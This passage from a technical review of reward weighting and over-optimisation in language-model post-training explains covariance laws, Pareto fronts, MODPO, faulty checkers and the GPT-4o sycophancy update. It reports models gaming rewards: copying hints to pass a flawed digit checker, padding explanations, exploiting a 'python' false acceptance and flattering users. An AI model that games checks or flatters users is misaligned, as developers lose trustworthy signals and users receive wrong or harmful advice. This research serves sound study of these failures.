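Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, found a related side effect with rule-checked rewards. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers, but each prompt also suggested an answer. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. The change closely matched the covariance between following the suggestion and each response's gain in probability. The match is weaker evidence than a forecast, because the calculation uses the policy's probabilities after each update. The result still confirms that a trait can become more common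 because it correlates with the reward, even if the reward doesn't measure it.

### What happens during a single update

The sensitivity formula compares finished policies trained at different weights. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, asked instead what one update does at a fixed weight. They considered an ideal update that multiplies each response's probability by exp(η·R), where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. For small steps:

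change in average r1 ≈ η · Cov(r1, R)

They call this the local covariance law. A component improves if responses with a higher combined reward also tend to score higher on that component, and declines if they tend to score lower. This is why a component with a positive weight could decline in the earlier example with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5.

Lu and Jiang illustrate the law with a policy that has only two responses to a prompt, one good and one bad for r1. If p is the chance of the bad response, then:

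Cov(r1, R) = p(1 − p) × (good r1 − bad r1) × (good R − bad R)

The covariance is negative whenever the bad response has the higher combined reward. Suppose the good response scores (1, 0), the bad one scores (0, 1), and w = 0.4, so their combined rewards are 0.4 and 0.6. If both responses start equally likely and η = 1, the probability of the bad response rises to 88% after ten updates and 98% after twenty. Average r1 falls from 0.5 to 0.12 and then 0.02, even though r1 has 40% of the weight.

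Ten of these updates produce the same policy as training to completion with β = 0.1. In general, the number of updates times the step size plays the role of 1/β. Without a KL penalty, how much the weight matters therefore depends partly on the length of training. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a model of training on noisy rule-checked rewards. In that model, the policy ends up at one extreme or the other without a KL penalty, while any β above zero leads to a stable mixture.

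The covariance depends on which responses the policy currently gives, so its sign can change during training. Suppose r1 rewards correctness, r2 rewards brevity, w = 0.4 and η = 0.1. The policy starts with three kinds of response:

| Response | Combined reward | Start | 80 updates | 200 updates | 300 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and wrong (0, 0) | 0 | 70% | 8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
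| Long and right (1, 0) | 0.4 | 29% | 79% | 35% | 7% |
| Short and wrong (0, 1) | 0.6 | 1% | 13% | 65% | 93% |

At first, right answers mostly compete with long wrong ones, so correctness and the combined reward rise together. Once the average combined reward passes 0.4, right answers score below average and start to become less likely. A developer who stopped after 80 updates would conclude that w = 0.4 works well.

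Real accuracy curves can have this shape for other reasons. Lu and Jiang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with equal weights on accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and its accuracy rose to 0.50 and then fell to 0.36. The same model finished at 0.535 when trained on accuracy alone, so most of the loss came from combining the components. Yet the covariance between accuracy and the combined reward was negative on fewer than 1% of training prompts. The law fit the results better on an instruction-following task, where helpfulness had a negative covariance on about 42% of prompts and ended slightly below its starting value.

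The mismatch on mathematics shows a limit of the law, which describes one small, ideal update to each prompt's probabilities separately. An actual update changes parameters that all prompts share, and small errors can add up over hundreds of steps. A negative covariance is a good reason to expect a component to decline, but a component may still decline when its covariance is positive.

### Do fixed weights miss good compromises?

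A common objection to weighted sums is that no choice of w can reach some of the best trade-offs. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, write that fixed linear weights "provably" fail to capture non-convex parts of the Pareto front, the set of outcomes where neither component can rise without the other falling. On a graph of average r1 against average r2, each value of w sets the angle of a straight line. Maximising the weighted sum means pushing that line outwards until it last touches the reachable outcomes. If the front has a dent, the last points the line touches are on either side of the dent, never at the bottom.

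The geometry is correct, but the front for an ideal policy has no dents. If one policy has average scores of (0.8, 0.2) and another has (0.2, 0.8), a policy that follows each half the time averages (0.5, 0.5). Mixing any two policies in different proportions reaches every point on the line between their averages, so the set of reachable averages is convex. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) proves the corresponding result for a broad class of sequential decision problems. Because the set is convex, every best trade-off between averages maximises the weighted sum for some w.

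Without a KL penalty, though, w may be a poor way to choose among these trade-offs. In the example with two responses, every mixture gives the same total at w = 0.5, and any other w selects one extreme. A KL penalty breaks the tie, so each w leads to exactly one mixture. If β is small, a developer can still get an intermediate mixture, but only by setting w very precisely.

The objection is much stronger for individual responses. If we add a compromise response that scores (0.4, 0.4) to the two that score (1, 0) and (0, 1), its combined reward is 0.4 at every w. The better of the other two always gets at least 0.5, so no weight makes the compromise the highest-scoring response. If the reference model gives all three equally often and w = 0.5, the ideal policy produces the compromise 31% of the time at β = 1, 16% at β = 0.1 and 0.3% at β = 0.02.

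This is the right result if only average scores matter, because an even mixture of the extremes averages (0.5, 0.5) and beats the compromise on both components. But each user sees only one response. If the prompt asks about combining two medicines, the mixture gives half the users a full answer with a dangerous omission and the other half a safe refusal, while the compromise gives everyone a partial answer with a warning. The compromise is better if a response needs both some helpfulness and some safety to be worth anything. For example, scoring each response by its weaker component gives the compromise 0.4 and both extremes 0.

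*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) makes the same distinction. It gives an example where a policy must always make the same choice and linear weights miss some of the best options.

A nonlinear formula doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that a mixture of a few deterministic policies is still optimal even when the formula applied to the averages is nonlinear. With two components, two policies are enough. To favour the compromise, a developer has to apply the formula to each response before averaging.

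The scale of the scores also affects whether a compromise loses. A response at (0.6, 0.6) would have the highest total for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. Taking the square root of every score turns (0.4, 0.4) into about (0.63, 0.63) and leaves the extremes unchanged, so the compromise would win at w = 0.5. Because the scale of a learned reward model is partly arbitrary, a response could lose under linear weights even if people would consider it a good compromise.

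### Limited models and imperfect training

A language model can't represent every probability distribution over responses. It may be able to learn either of two policies but not a mixture of them. Its Pareto front could then have dents. A developer could still get the mixture by training both policies and choosing between them at random for each request.

Lu and colleagues argue that fixed weights do badly because a model's average scores depend on its parameters in a highly nonlinear way. This alone doesn't create a dent in the front, whose shape depends only on which policies the model can represent, but it does make the best policy for a given w harder to find. If training stalls, two weights may give similar policies because neither run got close to its optimum, and the results would not show the true trade-off.

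According to Lu and Jiang, stalling is more likely when the policy rarely produces the best response and so has few chances to learn from it, when the best response has a low combined reward, or when the updates from different tokens partly cancel. These conditions differ between models, which may help explain why the same weights reduced accuracy in some models but not in others.

The effect of a small β can also depend on which policies the model can represent. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which analyses pass-or-fail rewards, an ideal policy with a small β keeps the reference model's variety among the valid responses. If the model can't represent that policy, training tends to concentrate it on a few responses that reliably pass. In that case, lowering β to make the policy follow the weight more closely may remove variety that the ideal policy would have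 kept.

### The same weight in a direct preference method

The tilted policy also shows where the weight belongs in a direct method such as DPO. In *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used it to develop MODPO, an extension of DPO to several components. They started from the formula for the ideal policy, as in DPO, but replaced the single reward with the combined reward w·r1 + (1 − w)·r2. They then solved for r1 and substituted the result into the Bradley-Terry formula for annotators' choices on r1.

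Let D be the log-ratio of policy to reference probability for response A, minus the same quantity for response B. The number that goes into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the score gap is:

(β/w) · D − ((1 − w)/w) · (r2(A) − r2(B))

The loss then has the same form as the loss used to train a reward model. Training requires comparisons for r1 and a separate reward model for r2. At w = 1, the second term disappears and the loss is ordinary DPO. As w approaches 0, both multipliers grow without limit.

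The second term, which Zhou and colleagues call the margin, can reverse the direction of training. In the locked-car example, A is 0.4 ahead on helpfulness and 0.6 behind on harmlessness. If annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, about 60% of them prefer A on helpfulness. With w = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the number above is 0.2·D + 0.6, which must equal 0.4 to match the annotators' choices, so D = −1. The policy should therefore reduce the odds of A by a factor of e, even though most annotators chose A for helpfulness. At w = 0.7, the same calculation gives D = 1. Both results agree with the tilted policy for this example.

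A simpler approach is to compute an ordinary DPO loss for each set of comparisons and take the weighted average of the losses. This averages the annotators' choice probabilities, not the underlying scores. Suppose response A is 4 points ahead of response B on r1 and 1 point behind on r2. With equal weights, the combined reward gap is 1.5 points. But the two choice probabilities are 98% and 27%, which average to 63%, and that corresponds to a gap of only 0.5 points. Averaging the losses weakens large score differences, so the same w leads to a different policy than averaging the rewards would.

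Zhou and colleagues compared MODPO with averaging the losses on helpfulness and harmlessness at six weights, using learned reward models to label the preferences and score the results. MODPO gave better trade-offs at both values of β they tried, 0.1 and 0.5. They attribute part of the difference to the difficulty of learning from two noisy sets of comparisons at once. MODPO took about 4 GPU-hours per model, compared with 14 for reinforcement learning on the weighted reward. Each new weight still requires another training run, but that run can reuse the reward model for r2. MODPO also has the limits of the weighted sum it reproduces, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that human preferences may not combine linearly.

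## When does a rising reward stop meaning better answers?

Over-optimisation is training that keeps raising a measured score while true quality falls. Under the local covariance law from the previous section, true quality starts to fall when its covariance with the combined reward turns negative. The average combined reward doesn't fall even then, because the reward's covariance with itself is its variance, which is never negative.

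Developers can't compute the covariance with true quality, because they don't know the true quality of every response. Experiments on over-optimisation therefore use a held-out evaluator, a measure of quality that training doesn't optimise.

### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the experiment that most later work builds on. Human ratings would have been too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

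They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning updates the policy itself, in most of these runs without a KL penalty. Under both methods the gold score rose and then fell as the responses moved away from the starting policy's. The formulas that fit best use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

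best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b·ln d)

Here a sets the early gain and b sets how fast the gain erodes, and their values differ between the two methods. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. The slope is a − 2b·d for best-of-n and a − b − b·ln d for reinforcement learning, where the extra −b comes from differentiating the logarithm.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
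|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | a / (2b) | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | a² / (4b) | b · e^(a/b − 1) |
| Distance d at which the whole gain is lost | a / b | e^(a/b) |

Best-of-n loses its whole gain at twice the distance where the gain peaks, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. Reinforcement learning loses its whole gain at e times its peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak.

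Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results at n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably doesn't hold when d is small. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the policy could move further before quality fell. The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

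One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a response about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a response about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The smooth curve appears only in averages over many prompts.

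For true quality to fall while the proxy rises, the proxy's errors must be concentrated in the responses that training favours. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. Ordinary noise in the proxy can't explain it. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise both follow bell curves with the same variance. Each extra proxy point then brings half a point of true quality on average, however high the proxy score already is, so quality rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls.

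The experiment leaves out human error in judging answers. Its gold model is correct by definition, but human annotators sometimes prefer an answer that only looks good.

### Direct methods and repeated rounds

A direct method such as DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still over-optimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on comparisons of summaries. They used DPO and two similar methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β. They then measured how often GPT-4 preferred each model's summaries to the ones in the dataset.

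The win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a small β, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest hardly did so when trained with IPO. The reinforcement learning curve from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about as well as that curve, so the data support a rise and fall but don't establish which formula describes it.

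This happens partly because comparisons constrain only the responses they contain. Suppose a dataset compares two responses twice, and each wins once. If the reference model gives them equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the policy also gives them equal probability. That could be 50% each, or 0.1% each with the other 99.8% going to responses that nobody has compared. Rafailov and colleagues also found that, among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy on comparisons indicated which had the higher win rate, so developers can't use those numbers to find the peak.

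One remedy is to collect new comparisons from the updated policy, retrain the reward model and repeat. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. If a and b stay the same in every round and the distances from each round sum to d, covering d in k rounds instead of one adds b·d·ln k to the gold score. Going from one round to two adds 0.69·b·d, but going from three to four adds only 0.29·b·d.

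Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four such rounds. Their policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled responses to 1,000 instructions per round. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero at KL divergences beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at those divergences when each round restarted from the original policy.

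Improvement slowed after three rounds, as the logarithm would suggest. This isn't a clean test of the formula, though, because the distances can't be added across rounds when the policy is restarted. Some over-optimisation remained in every design. Training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far gave the best results. Continuing from the previous round's policy was much riskier, because the policy over-optimised early and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

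### Training against a faulty checker

Policies can exploit rule-based checks as well as learned preferences. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) used GRPO to train a 0.5-billion-parameter model to replace digits in a sequence, with a checker that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint passed the check. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

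This design made the exploit very easy to find. Before GRPO, the researchers had also trained the model on a mixture in which 30% of the examples were wrong answers that passed the check. The 2.2% shows how bad the problem can get, but it is weak evidence of how bad it usually is.

Their analysis is more general. Let p be the share of responses that the checker accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a correct response, the share of correct responses is p·(1 − q). It falls whenever

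p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

For example, if p rises from 60% to 90% while q rises from 50% to 80%, correctness drops from 30% to 18%. In a simple simulation, the change in correctness during training depended on the starting value of q. Correctness rose throughout when q started at 10%, rose and then fell when it started at 30%, and fell throughout when it started at 50%.

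Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can detect the problem from the training record, because the prompts, responses, rewards and gradients would be the same if every accepted response had been correct. Somebody has to check some accepted responses independently. When the researchers checked a quarter of them and used the results to correct the updates, 95.2% of test responses were correct.

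Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task where a program could calculate the true score of every response. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why an access rule had allowed or blocked a request by naming the features of the request that mattered. Training on the true score for 150 steps raised that score from 0.731 to 0.871. The researchers then trained on a weaker check, which tested only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision. The score on the weaker check reached 0.940, while the true score fell to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, and one named eight features when three determined the decision.

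Some faulty checkers did no visible harm. A checker that couldn't distinguish closely related features still ranked most explanations correctly, and the policy improved nearly as much as it did with the exact score. When a checker checked only the stated decision, almost every response passed immediately, so 137 of the 150 steps had no training signal. The damage from the padding exploit reappeared in all ten replication runs, though its size varied and was within the noise in three.

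The kind of error therefore matters more than how often it occurs. This is also the main conclusion of *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies. In one of these studies, reversing the reward on a random 40% of questions reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's final mathematics score only from 75.85% to 72.02%. In another, training with a checker that wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python" left accuracy at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker. A policy can learn to trigger the second kind of error by writing "python", but it can't learn to trigger a random one. When a similar false acceptance occurred only half the time, it wasn't worth exploiting, and the policy didn't learn to do so.

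### Why a KL penalty may fail

The usual defence against over-optimisation is a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference model. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's coefficient, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from that model. A stronger penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve, so it had the same effect as stopping early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

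Staying close to the reference model isn't necessarily safe either, as the theoretical paper *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out. Suppose the reference model already uses an exploit in 10% of its responses. Using it in every response requires a KL divergence of only ln 10, or 2.3 nats. If the exploit earns half a point of undeserved reward and β = 0.1, the ideal policy from the previous section uses it 94% of the time. Limiting it to 20% would require a β of about 0.6, which would hold back a genuine half-point improvement just as much.

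The penalty can also fail when the proxy makes rare but enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy as true quality plus an error. They call the error heavy-tailed if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential function. They prove that with heavy-tailed error, some policies have arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence, with essentially no gain in true quality.

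A model can increase its average reward by giving slightly more probability to a few responses with huge reward errors. Raising the total probability of responses whose error is above t points to 1/t adds about one point or more to the average reward. The table shows the KL divergence this requires when the original probability of such an error is 1/t² (heavy-tailed) and when it is e^(−t) (light-tailed).

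| Error above | New share of responses | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10% | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| 100 points | 1% | 0.036 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 points | 0.01% | 0.0008 | 1.00 |

With a heavy tail, the same gain in reward requires less KL divergence as the errors get larger, so exploiting them raises the penalized objective at any positive β. With a light tail, the required divergence approaches one nat. Kwa and colleagues also prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, the optimal policy's true quality grows without limit as β shrinks, provided quality has no upper bound.

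The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed. Scores for text from a chat model roughly followed a bell curve. A search for sequences with extreme scores found one about 1.9 points above average, but the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Training the model to produce it 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02 points. Kwa and colleagues still doubt that real errors are independent of quality, so light tails don't guarantee that a higher reward means better answers.

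Capping a component's score removes the heavy tail in its error, but reducing its weight doesn't, because a heavy-tailed error multiplied by 0.01 is still heavy-tailed. A pass-or-fail check is already capped, but the digit-replacement result shows that a capped score can still be exploited.

### Two scores, each with its own proxy point

With two components, over-optimisation can begin at a different time for each. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They introduced the term "proxy point" for the value of a component beyond which raising it lowers true quality.

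They fine-tuned GPT-2 on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. The policy read a snippet of a conversation and wrote the next line. Two scores compared that line with what the person in the dataset had actually said:

- **METEOR** is a formula that measures overlap in words, synonyms and phrasing.
- **The intent score** is 1 if a trained classifier puts both lines in the same category, such as "inform" or "question", and 0 otherwise.

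Neither score comes from a learned preference model, and the held-out evaluator wasn't human. It averaged three other measures of overlap with the real reply and three measures of the output's variety and length, giving each group half the weight. Moskovitz and colleagues say they chose these metrics so that over-optimisation would occur for both scores, rather than to model human preferences.

They first trained policies on METEOR alone and on intent alone, with five random seeds for each and no KL penalty. In both cases the evaluation rose and then fell, and the score at which it peaked was the proxy point for that component. They then plotted the data from all the runs together, with METEOR and intent as the horizontal axes and the evaluation as the height, and fitted a smooth surface. The surface peaked at a different pair of values from the two separate proxy points. For later training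 runs, they set the thresholds at 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

The separate and joint points can differ because training on one score usually moves the other too. Suppose true quality is

r1 − r1² + r2 − r2²

where both scores start at 0. Quality is highest, at 0.5, when both scores are 0.5. If training on r1 alone also raises r2 half as fast, quality peaks when r1 = 0.6, because the rise in r2 hides some of the damage from too much r1. If training on r1 lowers r2 half as fast, quality peaks when r1 is only 0.2. Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict, so measuring their proxy points separately could lead a developer to stop much too early on both.

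The surface is weak evidence for the exact location of the joint point. It is a degree-10 polynomial in two variables, with 66 coefficients, fitted to data from runs that trained on only one score. Its peak is at a combination of scores that none of those runs reached. A follow-up test provides better evidence. Training that held the scores at the joint point got a higher evaluation than training that held them at the two separate points, and thresholds 10% higher or lower also gave worse results.

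### One weight and one stopping time

A developer training on a single score can stop when the held-out evaluator's rating peaks, but with two scores and a fixed weight, the developer has to choose one stopping time for both. In the invented example, suppose r1 and r2 both rise steadily, with r1 reaching 0.5 after 200 steps and r2 reaching it after 500.

| Stop after | r1 | r2 | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
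| 200 steps | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 241 steps | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| 500 steps | 1.25 | 0.50 | −0.06 |

Stopping at the best time gives 0.42, although 0.50 is possible. A larger weight on r2 might make both scores reach 0.5 together, but the developer would still have to stop then, because a longer run would push both past their proxy points. The best weight therefore depends on the length of training. Moskovitz and colleagues saw signs of this when they used fixed weights chosen for runs of 128,000 steps in runs three times as long. The evaluation results were less stable than with their own method, which adjusts the weights during training to hold each score at its proxy point.

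These results come from one small model, one dataset and an evaluator built to show the effect, so the values 0.23 and 0.48 don't apply to other setups. The hump for a single score is much better supported, since it also appears with learned reward models, direct methods and faulty checkers. A joint best point can differ from two separate ones in models other than GPT-2 too, because this follows from the arithmetic. The size of that difference is unknown for a modern assistant trained on helpfulness and harmlessness.

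Some components may have no proxy point. If a check for correct answers is accurate, and correctness is what the developer wants, a higher score on the check is always better. A learned preference score paired with the check could still have a proxy point. The developer would need to measure that point with both components in the reward, because adding the check changes which responses the policy gives.

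## What happens when one component has too little weight?

Suppose a developer rewards a chat assistant for complete answers and leaves readability out of the reward. Because space and the reader's attention are limited, each extra detail makes the answer a little harder to read. Training still pushes the model to add any detail that increases the reward, however slightly, because the reward doesn't fall when the answer becomes harder to read.

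*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) traces this problem to 1991 work by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that workers put too much of their effort into the tasks their employer can measure.

### The omitted-attribute theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when leaving something out of a reward does serious harm. Their model makes four assumptions:

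- A person cares about several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better.
- The attributes draw on shared resources, so beyond some point one can rise only if another falls.
- An agent maximises a proxy that rises with some of these attributes and ignores the others.
- Each attribute has a floor, a lowest possible value.

The first result is that if the agent settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute. That would increase the proxy, so the state couldn't be final.

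That may be tolerable if the floor is high. The second result is that, for any level of true value, however bad, optimising the proxy eventually brings true value down to that level or below if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy if and only if, for every level of true value, the feasible states with at least that value form a compact set (closed and bounded). Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad.

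Diminishing returns usually produce this situation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the true value gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. If sensitivity shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows, the agent eventually trades away attributes that matter a great deal for more of those that hardly matter any more.

They illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but rewards only the first two. True value rises at first, levels off, and then falls below where it started. The same happens if the designer rewards any other pair.

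In theory, the agent can avoid the damage by holding the omitted attributes at their starting values, or the designer can keep changing the proxy to reward whatever currently has the highest sensitivity. Both remedies are hard to apply to a quality nobody has thought of.

### How far the theorem applies to language models

The theorem is about components that are left out entirely, so it doesn't cover a component with a small positive weight. It also assumes that the agent optimises the proxy completely, while a KL penalty stops a policy before that point. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the damage from a flawed proxy grows exponentially as the penalty gets weaker.

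For the omitted quality to decline, it must also trade off against the rewarded one. Under the ideal policy described earlier, lowering β reduces an omitted component only while its covariance with the reward is negative. This is often true of helpfulness and harmlessness.

When an omitted quality does not compete with the rewarded ones, training does not work against it but does nothing to preserve it. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) writes the true reward as the training reward plus a missing part. If a correct answer earns the same training reward whether or not it follows the requested format, both kinds of answer can be optimal, and the training reward gives no incentive to follow the format.

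Rewards can also compete through the parameters that all prompts share. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, trained one policy on harmful and harmless prompts together. On harmful prompts, an automated moderation score rewarded the policy for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning and then giving a safe answer. In their first version, the harmful reasoning kept increasing and spread to the harmless prompts, where helpfulness fell even though a learned reward model and an AI judge were rewarding it.

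### Mild misweighting and neglect

A small example separates a slightly wrong weight from a missing component. A policy has one unit of effort to divide between two qualities, a and b. The true value is √a + √b, so each quality has diminishing returns, and the best split is half and half. The training reward is

w·√a + (1−w)·√b

The reward is highest when a little more effort would earn the same on either quality, which happens at

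a = w² / (w² + (1−w)²)

Putting this split into the true value and dividing by the best possible value, √2, gives

share of best value kept = 1 / √(2·(w² + (1−w)²))

The table also gives results with logarithms in place of the square roots in both the true value and the reward. The best split is still half and half, but training now chooses a = w, and the loss compared with the best split is −ln(4w(1−w)).

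| w | Effort on b (square roots) | Best value kept (square roots) | Effort on b (logarithms) | Points lost (logarithms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 31% | 98% | 40% | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 6% | 86% | 20% | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 1% | 78% | 10% | 1.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.01% | 71% | 1% | 3.23 |
| 1 | 0% | 71% | 0% | no limit |

With square roots, neglecting b completely loses at most 29% of the value, because √b can't fall below zero. Logarithms have no such floor, as in the second theorem. Each tenfold cut in a small weight on b lowers the value by about another 2.3 points, and removing b from the reward makes the loss unbounded. Logarithms are the better model for a quality that a response can't do without, such as accuracy in an answer about drug doses. Under square roots, a completely inaccurate answer would still have 71% of the value of an accurate one, which is too high.

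Even a modest weight therefore gives a lot of protection, as long as the effective weight isn't tiny. If an arbitrary choice of scale makes the scores for component a six times as large, w = 0.5 acts like w = 6/7, which keeps only 81% of the best value in the square-root example.

### Why behaviour moves before value does

At w = 0.6, effort on b falls by more than a third, but the true value falls by only 2%. The loss is small because, at the best split, a little more effort adds the same value on either quality, so moving some from b to a gains almost as much as it loses. If w is off by δ, effort on a changes by about 2δ, while the share of value lost is about 2δ².

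The same is true of the ideal policy with a KL penalty. If the best weight is w and a developer misses it by a small amount δ, the loss in the penalised objective is about

δ² × variance of (r1 − r2) / (2β)

In the earlier example, two responses score (1, 0) and (0, 1), β is 0.1, and the best weight is 0.5. Training at 0.52 instead raises the chance of the first response from 50% to 60%, but the loss is only 0.002 points. Two nearby weights can thus produce assistants that any user could tell apart, even though the difference in their overall quality may be too small to measure.

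This reassurance depends on the best behaviour changing smoothly with the reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a counterexample in which an agent can stay at an intermediate goal or try for a final goal with a large reward. If it tries for the final goal, it must spend a very long time in a state with little reward, so its average reward is low. If the proxy reward for the intermediate goal is even a small fraction of the final reward, the best policy is to stay there forever. A slight error in the reward then causes severe misalignment, because it changes which of two very different policies is best.

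### Misweighted rewards in simulators

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) compared misweighted rewards with other kinds of faulty reward. Its agents controlled traffic, set social-distancing rules in a simulated epidemic, played the Atari game Riverraid and gave insulin to a simulated patient. None of the agents was a language model, and every reward was a formula rather than a learned preference model.

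The researchers wrote nine faulty rewards and checked whether the true reward fell as they made the policies larger. Four of the nine included the right considerations but gave one too little weight. Among these four, the true reward fell only for the one that penalised lane changes too lightly. The other five replaced a consideration, left one out or measured it in too narrow an area, and the true reward fell for four of them.

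The epidemic simulator is the closest match to the split-effort example. Its true reward balanced health, economic and political costs. As policies grew larger, giving too little weight to health did not reduce the true reward, but ignoring political cost caused a sudden drop. Larger policies learned to impose strict rules before there were visible signs of infection. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but people would probably have resented it.

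In Riverraid, the true reward favoured staying alive and moving smoothly, but the training reward gave smoothness too little weight. Larger policies did no harm, but with longer training, both rewards rose at first and then the true reward fell. Four misweightings are too few to establish how often misweighting does harm, and their sizes aren't measured on a common scale. The results are consistent with the idea that neglecting a component is usually worse than mildly misweighting it, but they don't show how small a weight is safe.

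Correlation was no protection either. The training reward and the true reward remained positively correlated in most of the cases where training did harm.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case from a deployed language model is an update that made GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT, sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as endorsing a user's false belief when the prompt reveals that belief, but GPT-4o's behaviour was broader. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported, including praise for a decision to stop taking medication.

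OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

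Adding a component can reduce another's influence even if the other's stated weight stays the same. Suppose an honest reply leads a flattering one by 0.3 points on the primary score, but the flattering reply leads by 0.5 on user feedback. With a reward of r1 + ν·r2, the honest reply scores higher when ν is below 0.6. Above 0.6, training favours the flattering reply, although the weight on the primary score is still 1. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* models this kind of reward as a weighted mix of true acceptability and a spurious feature that users happen to like. In one of its examples, training makes acceptable responses rarer, even though the reward had looked like a good predictor of them.

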